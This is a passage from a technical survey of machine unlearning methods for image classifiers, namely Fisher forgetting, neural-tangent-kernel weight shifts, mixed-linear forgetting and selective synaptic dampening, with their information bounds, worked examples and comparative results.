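Ruling out a perfect membership test would take far more noise. The bound on the information would have to fall from 3,300 nats to below 0.69, a factor of about 4,800, and in the quadratic approximation the loss increase grows by the same factor. The network with the 3,300-nat bound had already lost about four points of test accuracy.

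## Scrubbing with a linear approximation, and limiting what outputs reveal

Fisher forgetting needs a lot of noise because it doesn't shift the original weights. In *Forgetting Outside the Box*, presented at the computer vision conference ECCV in 2020, Golatkar and colleagues restored that shift. They treated the network as linear in its weights, which gives a formula for the weights that retraining without the forgotten data would produce, and added noise to cover the formula's errors. They also bounded how much an attacker can learn from the outputs alone, which are usually all that users of an online service can see.

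### What an attacker can learn from outputs

The outputs come last in the chain from the forget set to the trained weights, the scrubbed weights and the outputs. By the data-processing inequality, they therefore can't reveal more than the scrubbed weights do:

I(forget set; outputs) ≤ I(forget set; scrubbed weights)

where I is the mutual information.

The outputs often reveal far less than the weights, because many different weight vectors produce the same outputs. Suppose a network's output depends only on w₁ + w₂. The scrubbed network is centred on (1.5, 0.5) and the retrained one on (0.5, 1.5), and each weight carries noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. An attacker who sees the weights gains up to ½(1 + 1)/0.01 = 100 nats, but one who sees only outputs gains nothing, since both sums are centred on 2 and have the same noise.

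The Gaussian formula used for Fisher forgetting assumed equal noise on both networks. Now let the scrubbed weights have centre h(w) and noise covariance Σ, and let the reference have centre w′, the retrained weights, and covariance Σ₀. With Δw = h(w) − w′ and k weights, the standard KL divergence between two Gaussians gives the weight-based bound:

I(forget set; scrubbed weights) ≤ average of ½ [ Δwᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ Δw + tr(Σ₀⁻¹Σ) − ln(|Σ|/|Σ₀|) − k ]

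The average runs over seeds and over possible forget sets.

For the outputs, let J be the matrix of their rates of change with respect to the weights. Small noise n in the weights changes the outputs by about Jn, so the outputs are also roughly Gaussian, with covariance C = JΣJᵀ. The reference outputs have covariance C₀ = J′Σ₀J′ᵀ, with J′ computed at the retrained weights. If Δf is the difference between the two networks' outputs before noise, and the attacker sees m output values, the output-based bound is

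I(forget set; outputs) ≤ average of ½ [ Δfᵀ C₀⁻¹ Δf + tr(C₀⁻¹C) − ln(|C|/|C₀|) − m ]

The main text of the paper omits the factor of ½ from the KL divergence formula and puts a plus sign before the logarithm instead of a minus sign. For a single weight with Δw = 0 and Σ equal to half of Σ₀, that version gives −1.19 nats, although a KL divergence can't be negative. The standard formula gives 0.10 nats.

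The weight-based bound sums a contribution from every weight, while the output-based bound sums one from every output value the attacker sees. The number of output values is the number of queries times the number of classes, so one query to a five-class network returns five. If each value differs by a tenth of its noise's standard deviation and the noises are independent, the total is 0.025 nats, compared with 5,000 nats for a million weights with the same relative difference.

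Repeating a query reveals nothing new, because the operator draws the noise once and leaves it in the weights. But two different queries can reveal more together than the sum of what each reveals alone. If the noise shifts both outputs equally, subtracting one from the other cancels it. In a linear network, enough different queries would determine every combination of weights that affects the outputs. Golatkar and colleagues leave open whether unlimited queries to a deep network would eventually reveal as much as its weights.

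Some queries reveal more than others because the bound divides the difference in outputs by the noise in those outputs. An output difference of 0.1 reveals 0.02 nats if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, while a difference of only 0.05 reveals 3.1 nats if the standard deviation is 0.02. An attacker would therefore look for inputs whose outputs barely respond to noise in the weights. In the paper's experiments, querying with images from the forget set revealed much more than querying with retained or test images.

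The output-based bound relies on a linear approximation that holds only for small noise, so it is least reliable when the operator adds the most noise, which is also when the bound looks best. Like the bound for Fisher forgetting, it also requires the retrained weights.

### The neural tangent kernel

Let w₀ be the pretrained weights, f₀(x) the pretrained network's output for input x, and g(x) the gradient of that output with respect to the weights. Near w₀, the network behaves approximately like

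f(x) = f₀(x) + g(x) · (w − w₀)

This is a linearised network. Its output is linear in the weights, although still a complicated function of the image.

Suppose a training step on image x′ moves the weights a small distance s along g(x′). The output for another image x then changes by s · g(x) · g(x′). The product

Θ(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′)

is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how much learning about one image changes the prediction for another. When it is zero, training on x′ leaves the output for x unchanged. With c classes, each image has c outputs and c gradients, so the kernel for N images is a matrix with cN rows and cN columns.

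In a linearised network the gradients g(x) never change, so neither does the kernel, and the end point of training has an exact formula. Theory shows that real networks approach this behaviour as their layers become wider. At practical widths they depart from it, which *On Unlearning for Time-series Forecasting* (2026) attributes to learning new features, randomness in training and approximations in the kernel.

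Golatkar and colleagues relied on pretraining instead of extreme width. Fine-tuning a pretrained network usually moves its weights only a short distance, where a linear approximation is more likely to hold. They also changed weight decay, a penalty that normally pulls the weights towards zero, to pull them towards w₀ instead. When they plotted training with and without the forget set, the two paths stayed close on a smooth, almost convex loss surface.

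### The shift towards the retrained weights

Assume a squared-error loss and training that continues until the network fits its data. Write G_r and G_f for the matrices whose rows are the gradients of the retained and forgotten examples, and Y_r and Y_f for their labels. Training on the retained data moves the weights only along combinations of the rows of G_r, so it ends at

w′ = w₀ + G_rᵀ Θ_rr⁻¹ (Y_r − f₀(D_r))

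where Θ_rr is the kernel among the retained examples and f₀(D_r) are the pretrained outputs for them. The same formula with all the data gives the original weights w. Subtracting one from the other gives the shift:

h(w) = w + P G_fᵀ M V

The matrix P = I − G_rᵀ Θ_rr⁻¹ G_r removes the part of each forget-set gradient that lies in the span of the retained data's gradients. In the linear approximation, moving the weights along what remains does not change the output for any retained example.

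The vector V is the change that the outputs for the forget set need. The original network outputs the labels Y_f, and the retrained network would output a prediction based only on retained data, so

V = f₀(D_f) + Θ_fr Θ_rr⁻¹ (Y_r − f₀(D_r)) − Y_f

The matrix M = (Θ_ff − Θ_fr Θ_rr⁻¹ Θ_rf)⁻¹ reweights the projected gradients so that, added together, they produce exactly this change.

For example, take a network with two weights, output w · x and starting weights (0, 0). The retained example is x = (1, 0) with label 1, and the example to forget is x = (1, 2) with label 5. Training on both gives w = (1, 2). Training on the retained example alone gives (1, 0), because its gradient never touches the second weight. To get from one to the other:

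1. Projecting the forget-set gradient (1, 2) away from (1, 0) leaves (0, 2).
2. The retrained network would output 1 for the forgotten example instead of 5, so V = −4.
3. The squared length of (0, 2) is 4, so M = ¼.
4. The shift is (0, 2) × ¼ × (−4) = (0, −2), which moves (1, 2) to (1, 0).

The paper prints the forget-set terms in V as Y_f − f₀(D_f), with the opposite sign. In the example, that sign makes V equal to 6 and moves the weights to (1, 5), further from the retrained network's weights than they were at the start.

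### Where the Newton step fails

A Newton step on the retained loss cannot solve this example. The retained loss is ½(w₁ − 1)², which doesn't depend on w₂. Its curvature is therefore 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second, so the curvature matrix has no inverse. The gradient at (1, 2) is zero because the original network already fits the retained example. The kernel formula finds the right value of w₂ because it also uses the starting point of training.

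Every network with more weights than outputs on its training data has such flat directions. In the experiments, the 475 retained images had five outputs each, one per class, for a total of 2,375 outputs, compared with millions of weights.

Weight decay removes much of the difference between the two methods. A penalty of ½γ‖w − w₀‖² gives every direction a curvature of at least γ. In the example, the penalty has gradient 2γ and curvature γ at w₂ = 2, so a Newton step that includes it subtracts 2 and reaches the right answer. For any linearised network with this penalty, an exact Newton step and the kernel formula give the same weights. The experiments used a penalty of this kind, so the kernel's practical advantage is mainly a smaller matrix to invert, with 2,375 rows instead of one per weight. Hsu and colleagues therefore describe the method as an extension of the Newton update.

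Golatkar and colleagues had to adjust the formula for real networks. Classifiers use a different loss, which should add a curvature term to the kernel, but the formula worked better without it. Computing the gradients at the trained weights instead of at w₀ also gave a better direction.

Even then the shift was usually too short, perhaps because real training takes discrete steps while the formula assumes continuous training. A geometric construction lengthened the shift without changing its direction. The actual trained weights and the linearised network's two predicted end points, for training with and without the forget set, form three corners of a trapezium with equal slanting sides. The fourth corner is the estimate of the retrained weights.

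### Less noise, in a different shape

The noise only has to hide the distance that remains after the shift, so a shift that cuts this distance to a tenth cuts the rise in loss to a hundredth while leaving the same amount of information.

The complete procedure is

S(w) = h(w) + n, with n drawn from N(0, λF⁻¹)

where F is the Fisher information matrix on the retained data, computed at the shifted weights. With F in place of B, the condition ΣBΣ = λΣ_h from Fisher forgetting gives the earlier shape, F^(−1/2), when the remaining error has the same variance in every direction. It gives F⁻¹ when the error covariance is Σ_h = σ²F⁻¹, because Σ = √λ · σ · F⁻¹ then makes the left side λσ²F⁻¹FF⁻¹ = λσ²F⁻¹. The λ in the procedure is just an overall scale for the noise.

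The table shows how much the choice matters in the earlier example of two weights with curvatures 100 and 1. It gives the rise in loss multiplied by the remaining information, a product that does not depend on the scale of the noise. Lower values are better.

| Error variance of the two weights | Noise shaped like F^(−1/2) | Noise shaped like F⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| 0.0001 and 0.01 | 0.030 | 0.010 |

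Using the wrong noise shape makes the trade-off 1.7 times worse when the error is equal in all directions, and three times worse when it is larger in the flat directions. Golatkar and colleagues had already obtained better results with F⁻¹, which suggests that the error is larger in the flat directions, but they did not measure its shape after the shift.

F⁻¹ has the same weakness as the Newton step. With 475 images and five classes, the full Fisher matrix has nonzero curvature in at most 1,900 directions, and the formula gives infinite noise in all the others. The diagonal Fisher rarely contains an exact zero, but its smallest entries can still produce noise too large for a local approximation to hold.

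### Results with 500 images

Golatkar and colleagues pretrained an All-CNN (a small convolutional network) and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 or Lacuna-100. They then fine-tuned all the weights on 100 training images from each of the first five classes of CIFAR-10 or Lacuna-10, until the networks made no training errors. The forget set was 25 images from a single class, and they ran each experiment three times. The Fisher baseline also used noise with covariance proportional to F⁻¹, so the main difference between the two methods was the shift.

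Their graphs show that networks treated with Fisher forgetting made many errors on retained and test images, while the shifted networks mostly stayed within the range of the retrained ones. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) ran the public code for both methods on the same set-up and give numbers in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*.

| | CIFAR, ResNet-18 | CIFAR, All-CNN | Lacuna, ResNet-18 | Lacuna, All-CNN |
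|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-set error, retrained | 28.8% | 28.8% | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| Forget-set error, kernel shift | 22.4% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Forget-set error, Fisher | 4.8% | 15.2% | 6.4% | 39.3% |
| Retained-data error, kernel shift | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Retained-data error, Fisher | 14.0% | 31.8% | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Test error, original | 24.2% | 24.1% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| Test error, retrained | 24.9% | 24.4% | 5.8% | 4.6% |
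| Test error, kernel shift | 24.4% | 24.2% | 5.6% | 4.5% |
| Test error, Fisher | 31.6% | 42.6% | 14.0% | 52.5% |

The kernel shift kept test error within 0.2 points of the original network's in all four cases. On CIFAR with the ResNet-18, the shifted network's error on the forget set was close to the retrained network's, given standard deviations of 9.2 and 5.9 points. With the All-CNN, the shift moved that error only about halfway from the original network's level to the retrained network's. Fisher noise alone damaged the ResNet-18's performance more on the retained CIFAR images than on the images it was supposed to forget.

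Kurmanji and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the kernel method forgets poorly, partly because one of their applications calls for the highest possible error on the forget set instead of the retrained network's error. Stronger evidence comes from another test, in which they swapped the labels of 50 images in one CIFAR class with those of 50 in another, trained on the result, and used each method to forget all 100. On test images, the original ResNet-18 confused the two classes 92 times on average, and a retrained one 18 times. The kernel shift reduced this to 52, and Fisher forgetting to 79. The forget set was a fifth of the training data instead of a twentieth. Kurmanji and colleagues suspect that such methods, which rely on the retrained weights being close to the original ones, fail when they are not.

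In tests by Golatkar and colleagues, the membership inference attack labelled forgotten images as training data about as often in the shifted networks as in the retrained ones, and more often in networks that had only trained further on the retained data. Its result on Fisher-scrubbed networks suggested a Streisand effect. These rates are coarse because each image in a forget set of 25 changes them by four percentage points. The shifted networks also did better on relearn time than the original network and the other methods.

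Golatkar and colleagues also compared the network's output probabilities with a retrained network's at points along the line from the original weights to the shifted ones. On the forget set, the difference fell steadily and was smallest at the shifted weights, so the corrected length of the shift was about right. On the retained data, the difference stayed low throughout.

Adding more noise raised the test error and lowered both the weight-based and output-based bounds. Across the noise scales tested, the weight-based bound ranged from roughly 100 to 10,000 nats, and the output-based bound for a single query ranged from roughly 0.1 to 10 nats. At the same test error, the output-based bound was smaller by orders of magnitude.

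Even 100 nats is far too high to rule out a perfect membership test by an attacker who has the weights. At a divergence of 0.1 nats, an attacker who makes one query could tell the scrubbed network from the reference at most 61% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. This limit follows from Pinsker's inequality, which uses the KL divergence between two distributions to bound how well any test can tell them apart. More queries weaken that protection, and the lowest bounds come with the highest test errors.

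### The cost of the kernel

Golatkar and colleagues say the method's main limitation is computation. Storing the matrices takes memory proportional to c²N², where N is now the number of retained examples, and the running time grows with that quantity multiplied by the number of weights. With 475 images and five classes, the kernel has 5.6 million entries. With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and ten classes, it would have 250 billion, which would take about a terabyte at four bytes each. The operator also needs access to all the retained data.

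One way to reduce the computation is to fine-tune and scrub only a few weights. *Fast-NTK* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) used between 0.05% and 4.88% of the weights, choosing normalisation layers in convolutional networks and small added inputs called prompts in vision transformers. The method scaled to networks with 88 million weights and datasets of 5,000 images. Using fewer weights makes each gradient shorter, but the kernel still has a row for every output of every example, so its size still grows with the square of the number of examples.

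Li and colleagues removed a whole class and applied the shift without noise. On a small vision transformer with 500 CIFAR-10 images per class, accuracy on held-out images was 80.6%, the same as after retraining. But training on random labels for the forgotten class gave 80.3%, and relearning the class took one epoch in all three cases, so this experiment barely distinguishes the methods. The shift matched retraining less closely in other tests. On a ResNet-110 with the same data, held-out accuracy was 60.6%, against 65.6% for the retrained network. On their largest transformer, with 20 classes of a harder image collection, it was 23.3% against 30.3%.

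## Mixed-linear forgetting: building the network so that it can forget

The kernel shift treats an ordinary network as if it were linear, so its estimate of the retrained weights is always somewhat wrong. Golatkar and colleagues avoided this error in *Mixed Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks* by training the linear approximation itself.

The operator has to know in advance that some of the training data will never be withdrawn. The operator trains an ordinary network on these core data, which might be a large public collection such as ImageNet. The operator then uses the data that people may later withdraw, called user data, to train only a second set of weights, and the model's output depends linearly on these weights.

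### Two sets of weights

The model is the linearised network of the kernel method, with the core weights as its fixed point:

f(x) = f_c(x) + ∇f_c(x) · u

where x is an image, f_c is the core network, ∇f_c(x) is the gradient of its output with respect to its weights, and u is the vector of user weights.

Training has two stages. The core network learns from the core data with the usual classification loss, and its weights are then frozen. The user weights minimise a squared error with an L2 penalty over the n user examples:

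L(u) = (1/2n) Σ ‖f_c(x) + ∇f_c(x) · u − y‖² + (μ/2) ‖u‖²

The label vector y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Because the output is linear in u, this loss is exactly quadratic, and the penalty gives it a single minimum. A Newton step on the retained user data therefore lands on that minimum from any starting point:

u → u − H⁻¹g

Here g and H are the gradient and curvature of the retained loss. The result equals the user weights that retraining would produce, because the forget set never influenced the core network.

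For example, suppose a model has one user weight u, a core output of 0 and a gradient of 1 for every image. Three retained examples have the label 1, the example to forget has the label 5, and μ is 0.25. Training on all four gives u = 1.6, and training on the retained three gives u = 0.8. At u = 1.6, the retained loss has gradient 1 and curvature 1.25, so the step subtracts 1/1.25 = 0.8 and reaches the retrained value. The penalty causes some error even in this example, because the retrained model predicts 0.8 for examples whose label is 1.

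An operator can also remove all the user data at once by setting u to zero, which leaves only the core network. If the core data had no examples of the task's labels, that network's accuracy on the task will be no better than chance.

### Finding the step without inverting a matrix

H is too large to build for a deep network, so Golatkar and colleagues instead look for the vector v that minimises

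½ vᵀHv − gᵀv

The gradient of this expression is Hv − g, which is zero exactly when v = H⁻¹g. The first term needs no matrix either, because

vᵀHv = average of ‖∇f_c(x) · v‖² + μ‖v‖²

where the average runs over the retained examples. (The paper prints a sum in place of the average, which doesn't match its loss.) The product ∇f_c(x) · v is a Jacobian-vector product, the rate at which the output for x changes when the weights move in the direction v. A modified forward pass computes it by tracking, at every layer, both the usual values and their rates of change. This costs about twice as much as an ordinary pass and never requires the gradients themselves.

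Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a small batch of examples, then finds v. This is closely related to further training on the retained data. Such training barely affects what an ordinary network remembers, as the Lacuna-10 experiments showed, but here the loss is quadratic and has only one minimum for SGD to reach. In directions that the retained data don't constrain, only the penalty pulls the weights back, so a small μ makes forgetting slow.

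Golatkar and colleagues compute g once over all the retained data and estimate only the curvature term from batches. The sampling error in that term is proportional to v, which is small when the forgetting request is small. Ordinary further training also estimates g from batches, which adds a sampling error that persists even at the minimum. For the same number of steps, computing g in full gave a lower test error and left less information about the forgotten data.

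Gradient descent stops after a finite number of steps, so some error remains. In the example, a step size of 0.4 halves the remaining error each time, so after three steps u is 0.9 instead of 0.8. To hide this difference, the method ends by adding Gaussian noise of equal size to every weight. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the Gaussian formula gives 50 nats after three steps and 0.003 nats after ten. Better optimisation thus makes most of the noise that Fisher forgetting would need unnecessary.

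### The bound for repeated requests

People withdraw data at different times, so *Mixed Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks* bounds the information that the final weights hold about all the forget sets together, after any number of equally sized requests:

information ≤ [ c₀γ^τ (c₁r²/σ² + d) + c₂/(Bσ²) ] / [ 1 − (1 + α)γ^τ ]

The c's are positive constants, and α is a small positive number that the proof is free to choose.

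Each request takes τ SGD steps. Each step multiplies the upper bound on the squared distance from the minimum by γ = 1 − μ²/β², where μ is the penalty and β is the largest curvature of the loss. A larger μ makes γ smaller, so forgetting is faster.

The fraction of the data in each request is r, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Removing that data moves the minimum by a distance at most proportional to r. Squaring this distance and dividing by the noise variance gives the r²/σ² term, which is 100 times larger for a request to remove 10% of the data than for a request to remove 1%.

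The number of weights, d, appears because of the noise added for earlier requests. That noise has an average squared length of dσ², and the next update has to undo it. Dividing by σ² leaves d, so adding more noise doesn't reduce this term. Taking more steps does reduce it, because the term is multiplied by γ^τ.

With a constant learning rate and batch size B, SGD keeps moving around the minimum by an amount that depends on the variation between batches. Larger batches or more noise can remove the part of the bound due to this movement, but extra steps can't.

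The bound doesn't depend on the number of requests, because each update multiplies the error inherited from the previous one by (1 + α)γ^τ. If that factor is ½, the inherited errors add up to at most 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or 2. The proof assumes that at least half of the user data remain. It also covers only the final weights, so a copy of the model saved before a deletion still holds the deleted information.

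The theorem gives a weak numerical guarantee. If μ is 0.0005, the value used for CIFAR-10, and β is 1, the factor γ^τ takes four million steps to fall to 37%. Three passes over CIFAR-10 in batches of 64 take about 2,300 steps and reduce it by less than 0.1%. The resulting bound is tens of millions of nats per weight. Actual forgetting was probably much better than this, because the theorem assumes a constant learning rate of μ/β², or 0.0005 here, whereas the experiments started at 0.01 with momentum and halved the rate after each pass. An earlier line of the proof gives a sharper figure, the squared distance between the updated and retrained weights divided by σ², but like the earlier bounds it requires the retrained weights.

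### The forgetting experiments

Golatkar and colleagues used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and linearised only its final layers. They tested it on six datasets: Caltech-256 (everyday objects), MIT-67 (indoor scenes), Stanford Dogs, CUB-200 (bird species), FGVC Aircrafts and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they made the network forget a random 10% of the training data through ten successive requests of 1%.

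After mixed-linear forgetting, models matched retrained ones on every readout function: error rates, output probabilities, membership inference and relearn time. Networks treated with Fisher noise did not, and they differed most in relearn time. Mixed-linear forgetting also did better than Fisher noise when the forget set was a whole class of Caltech-256 or Aircrafts.

In the trade-off plots for Caltech-256 and Aircrafts, the remaining information falls and the test error rises as σ grows. The useful range of σ was 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³. (The main text writes the noise as σ² times a standard Gaussian, but the proof treats σ as the standard deviation.) Extra passes over the data also reduce the remaining information, with diminishing returns, so an operator can achieve some forgetting by using more computation instead of giving up accuracy.

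Two or three passes were enough for each request, 16 to 25 times fewer than the 50 epochs used for retraining. The settings in the appendix show four passes for MIT-67, CUB-200 and Aircrafts, which is 12.5 times fewer.

### Where the accuracy goes

*Mixed Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks* describes a way to forget data "without having to trade off the model accuracy". This is a fair description of the deletion step, because the resulting model performs like a retrained one. But the retrained model is also mixed-linear, so the comparison leaves out any accuracy lost by choosing that design.

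*LQF* (Achille, Golatkar and colleagues, 2020) measured that loss and developed the training recipe behind the method. It made three changes to help linearised networks. It replaced the usual classification loss, which had made training unstable, with squared error. It replaced standard ReLU units with leaky ReLU units, because standard units output zero for every negative input and so have a zero gradient there, which leaves a linearised network nothing to adjust. It also used K-FAC to rescale the training steps by an approximate curvature. The table gives test errors for a ResNet-50.

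| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | Linearised, three changes | Linearised, no changes | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 | 14.1% | 14.5% | 15.4% | 15.7% |
| MIT-67 | 20.5% | 20.7% | 23.1% | 24.3% |
| Stanford Dogs | 13.8% | 12.4% | 10.5% | 9.9% |
| CUB-200 | 19.6% | 24.0% | 28.4% | 29.2% |
| FGVC Aircrafts | 14.5% | 34.5% | 48.4% | 54.2% |
| Stanford Cars | 9.6% | 27.1% | 39.4% | 47.3% |

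On tasks close to ImageNet, linearisation loses little or no accuracy. On Stanford Dogs, training only the last layer did best, so linearising more layers gave no benefit. On Aircrafts, linearisation more than doubled the error, raising it by 20 points before any data was deleted. A first-order approximation is good only near its starting point, and telling aircraft variants apart requires features that the network didn't learn from ImageNet.

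The forgetting experiments kept the first two changes but used plain SGD, although Achille and colleagues had found that dropping K-FAC noticeably raised the error. For Aircrafts and CUB-200, the two datasets in these experiments on which linearisation had lost the most accuracy, they also treated 30% of the training images as core data that nobody would withdraw. With ImageNet alone as core data, both the test error and the remaining information on Aircrafts were higher. An operator with a specialised task therefore needs permanent data from that task, and a request to delete a core example would mean retraining everything.

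The L2 penalty weakens the claim further. Golatkar and colleagues found that the mixed-linear model and an ordinary network had similar accuracy with a penalty of 0.00001. For the forgetting experiments they raised it to 0.0005 or 0.001, 50 to 100 times larger, because a stronger penalty makes forgetting easier. They acknowledge that too strong a penalty hurts accuracy. The accuracy comparison therefore doesn't describe the models used in the forgetting experiments.

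The design still compares well with protecting everyone in advance through differential privacy. *Tangent Transformers for Composition, Privacy and Removal* (Liu, Golatkar and Soatto, 2023) linearised the last attention block of a large vision transformer. On CUB-200, the linearised model reached 89.0% accuracy with normal training, 82.2% with private training at ε = 8 and 46.3% at ε = 1. On Stanford Cars, the figures were 67.2%, 26.8% and 4.3%. Private training of the ordinary, non-linear block did worse in every case, with 11.0% on CUB-200 at ε = 1, so a linear model at least tolerates noise better.

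### Has the approach scaled?

Researchers have applied linearised training to larger networks, mostly by linearising a small part of each. Liu and colleagues linearised seven attention blocks and got an average accuracy of 84.5% over seven datasets, against 85.5% for ordinary fine-tuning and 81.6% for training only the classification layer. The gap with ordinary fine-tuning was again much larger on Aircrafts, where accuracy was 60.5% against 77.7%. Linearising just the last block gave nearly the same average, 84.3%, with under 5% of the trainable weights. Linearising the entire network can double the computation needed for every prediction for as long as the model is in use.

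Liu and colleagues also found a way to delete data without a Newton step or noise. They split the training data into portions, trained separate user weights on each and averaged the results. Because the model is linear in these weights, averaging them is the same as averaging the models' outputs, and subtracting one portion's weights removes its data exactly. With 50 portions, however, average accuracy was 75.7%, down from 84.3% for a single linearised model, and dropping half of the portions lowered it by another 4.0 points. Deleting an example this way also discards the rest of its portion, unless the operator retrains that portion without that example.

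*Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning* (Ahmed, Basaran and colleagues, 2025) reuses mixed-linear networks to delete data when the operator no longer has the retained data. The method estimates the curvature of the loss on the retained data from the trained weights and the forget set. It assumes that small changes to the weights raise the loss by similar amounts on the retained data and the forget set. Computing the estimate means solving an optimisation problem over a full curvature matrix, which is feasible only for a small number of weights.

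In *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) take the curvature from a substitute dataset instead, and add more noise the more that dataset differs from the original. They tested a mixed-linear network only on CIFAR-10. After forgetting 10% of the data, the network had a test accuracy of 85.2%, and a membership inference attack was right 52.1% of the time, close to guessing. When they removed a whole class, the network still recognised 5.1% of that class's images, compared with 4.2% when they used the curvature from the original data. Most of their other experiments used a linear classifier on features from a fixed network.

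That narrower design is also the subject of several papers from 2026. *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models* (2026) describes it as increasingly common: a large pretrained network stays frozen, and private data train only a linear layer on top, with squared error and an L2 penalty. If each row of X holds the features of one example and Y holds the labels, the best weights are A⁻¹B, where

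A = XᵀX + λI and B = XᵀY

and λ is the strength of the penalty. To delete an example with features x and label y, the operator subtracts xxᵀ from A and xyᵀ from B. With a thousand features A has only a million entries, so the operator can store it and solve for the weights directly. There is no optimisation error to hide and no need for noise.

*Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026) tests this method on frozen text features. The updated weights differed from weights recalculated from scratch by at most about 10⁻¹², which is rounding error. Accuracy was 89.5% on news topics and 83.7% on the sentiment of film reviews. Freezing the features causes the loss of accuracy, and the last column of the table above shows how large the loss can be when the features suit the task badly.

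*Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) points out that exact deletion of this kind covers only the data used after pretraining if the method relies on a frozen pretrained network. The frozen features come from other people's images, so the model still depends on those images permanently. The paper's main design instead uses hand-written features that involve no training images.

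## Selective synaptic dampening: shrinking weights instead of adding noise

Mixed-linear forgetting only works if the operator planned for deletion before training. Selective synaptic dampening, like Fisher forgetting, works on an ordinary network that is already trained, but it adds no noise. It finds the weights that matter much more to the forget set than to the training data as a whole and shrinks them towards zero. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup introduced the method in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (2023) and presented it at the AI conference AAAI in 2024.

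Selective synaptic dampening starts from the observation that large networks memorise some of their training examples. Weights that are important for only a few examples probably hold memorised detail, while weights that are important for all of them hold general knowledge. On this view, it is acceptable for a network to still recognise that a picture shows a person, as long as it can no longer identify which person.

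### The rule

The method scores each weight with the diagonal Fisher, computed from the true labels. For a dataset D, the score of weight i is

F_i(D) = average over D of (∂loss/∂w_i)²

The operator computes this once on all the training data, giving F_all, and once on the forget set, giving F_forget. If F_forget is greater than α · F_all, the weight changes to

w → w · min(λ · F_all / F_forget, 1)

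and otherwise it stays as it is. The threshold α decides which weights to shrink, and λ decides how far.

Foster and colleagues chose this rule after rejecting two simpler ones. Zeroing every weight with a nonzero F_forget would wreck the network, because nearly every weight has some effect on the forget set. Zeroing only the weights above the threshold would treat a weight just above it the same as one far above it.

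Here are three weights with α = 10 and λ = 1, the values that Foster and colleagues used for ResNet-18 on the CIFAR datasets:

| Old weight | F_all | F_forget | Ratio | Multiply by | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 9 | 1 (below threshold) | 0.6 |
| −0.5 | 0.002 | 0.025 | 12.5 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.002 | 0.160 | 80 | 0.0125 | 0.01 |

The rule is less gradual than it looks. A selected weight has a ratio above α, so its multiplier is always below λ/α, which is 0.1 here. Every weight therefore either keeps its full value or loses more than 90% of it. For face recognition, Foster and colleagues used α = 50 and λ = 0.1, so each selected weight kept less than 0.2% of its value, which is practically the same as deleting it. (The paper's pseudocode takes the minimum after multiplying by the weight. Read literally, that would leave the −0.5 unchanged, because −0.5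 is less than −0.04. The equation in the text is correct.)

Using F_all instead of a score for the retained data alone lets the operator discard the training data after computing it. Foster and colleagues argue that the two scores are nearly identical when the forget set is small. But F_all includes the forget set, so the ratio of F_forget to F_all can be no higher than the total number of examples divided by the number to forget. For a CIFAR-20 class, which is 5% of the data, the maximum is 20, and a weight exceeds a threshold of 10 only if it is more than 19 times as important to the forget set as to the retained data. If the forget set were 10% of the data, no weight could exceed that threshold.

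Selective synaptic dampening changed only 1.7% of the weights to forget the rocket class of CIFAR-100. Because the method doesn't repair the network afterwards, Foster and colleagues expect the network to handle only a limited number of forgetting requests before its accuracy on the retained data falls.

### The comparison with Fisher forgetting

Foster and colleagues compared the two methods on a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights. CIFAR-20 groups the classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 larger ones, so rockets, for example, belong to a vehicle class. The attack rate in the table is the share of the forget set that a membership inference attack labels as training data.

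| | CIFAR-20: vehicle class | CIFAR-100: rocket class | CIFAR-20: rocket subclass | CIFAR-10: 100 random images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained accuracy, retrained | 82.1% | 72.8% | 81.5% | 91.5% |
| Retained accuracy, Fisher | 5.8% | 1.2% | 5.2% | 12.7% |
| Retained accuracy, dampening | 83.0% | 74.5% | 82.4% | 88.7% |
| Forget-set accuracy, retrained | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.7% | 94.1% |
| Forget-set accuracy, Fisher | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 11.9% |
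| Forget-set accuracy, dampening | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 93.6% |
| Attack rate, retrained | 13.5% | 1.0% | 3.9% | 74.2% |
| Attack rate, Fisher | 47.1% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 46.6% |
| Attack rate, dampening | 6.7% | 2.2% | 10.8% | 72.7% |
| Seconds, retrained | 441 | 1,805 | 453 | 308 |
| Seconds, Fisher | 5,871 | 28,744 | 6,154 | 3,225 |
| Seconds, dampening | 122 | 120 | 121 | 121 |

Fisher forgetting reduced the network's accuracy to near chance in every case. It also took more than ten times as long as retraining, even though approximate methods are meant to be faster.

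The times include loading the model and computing the test results, which took about 114 seconds for the vehicle class when the model was left unchanged, so dampening took about 8 seconds. Computing F_all accounted for 84% of those 8 seconds, so a later request that reused F_all would take little more than a second.

The running time of Fisher forgetting rises almost in proportion to the number of classes, from 3,225 seconds for ten to 28,744 for a hundred. This would make sense if the program computes a gradient for every possible label of every image, as the exact Fisher matrix requires. Dampening computes gradients only for the true labels, so much of its speed probably comes from using a cruder score, which Fisher forgetting could also use.

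### Why Fisher forgetting collapsed

Golatkar and colleagues found much less damage in their own experiments, where error on the retained data never exceeded 10.4% after Fisher forgetting, compared with about 94% on the CIFAR-20 class here. The two sets of experiments differ in pretraining, network size and possibly the amount of noise.

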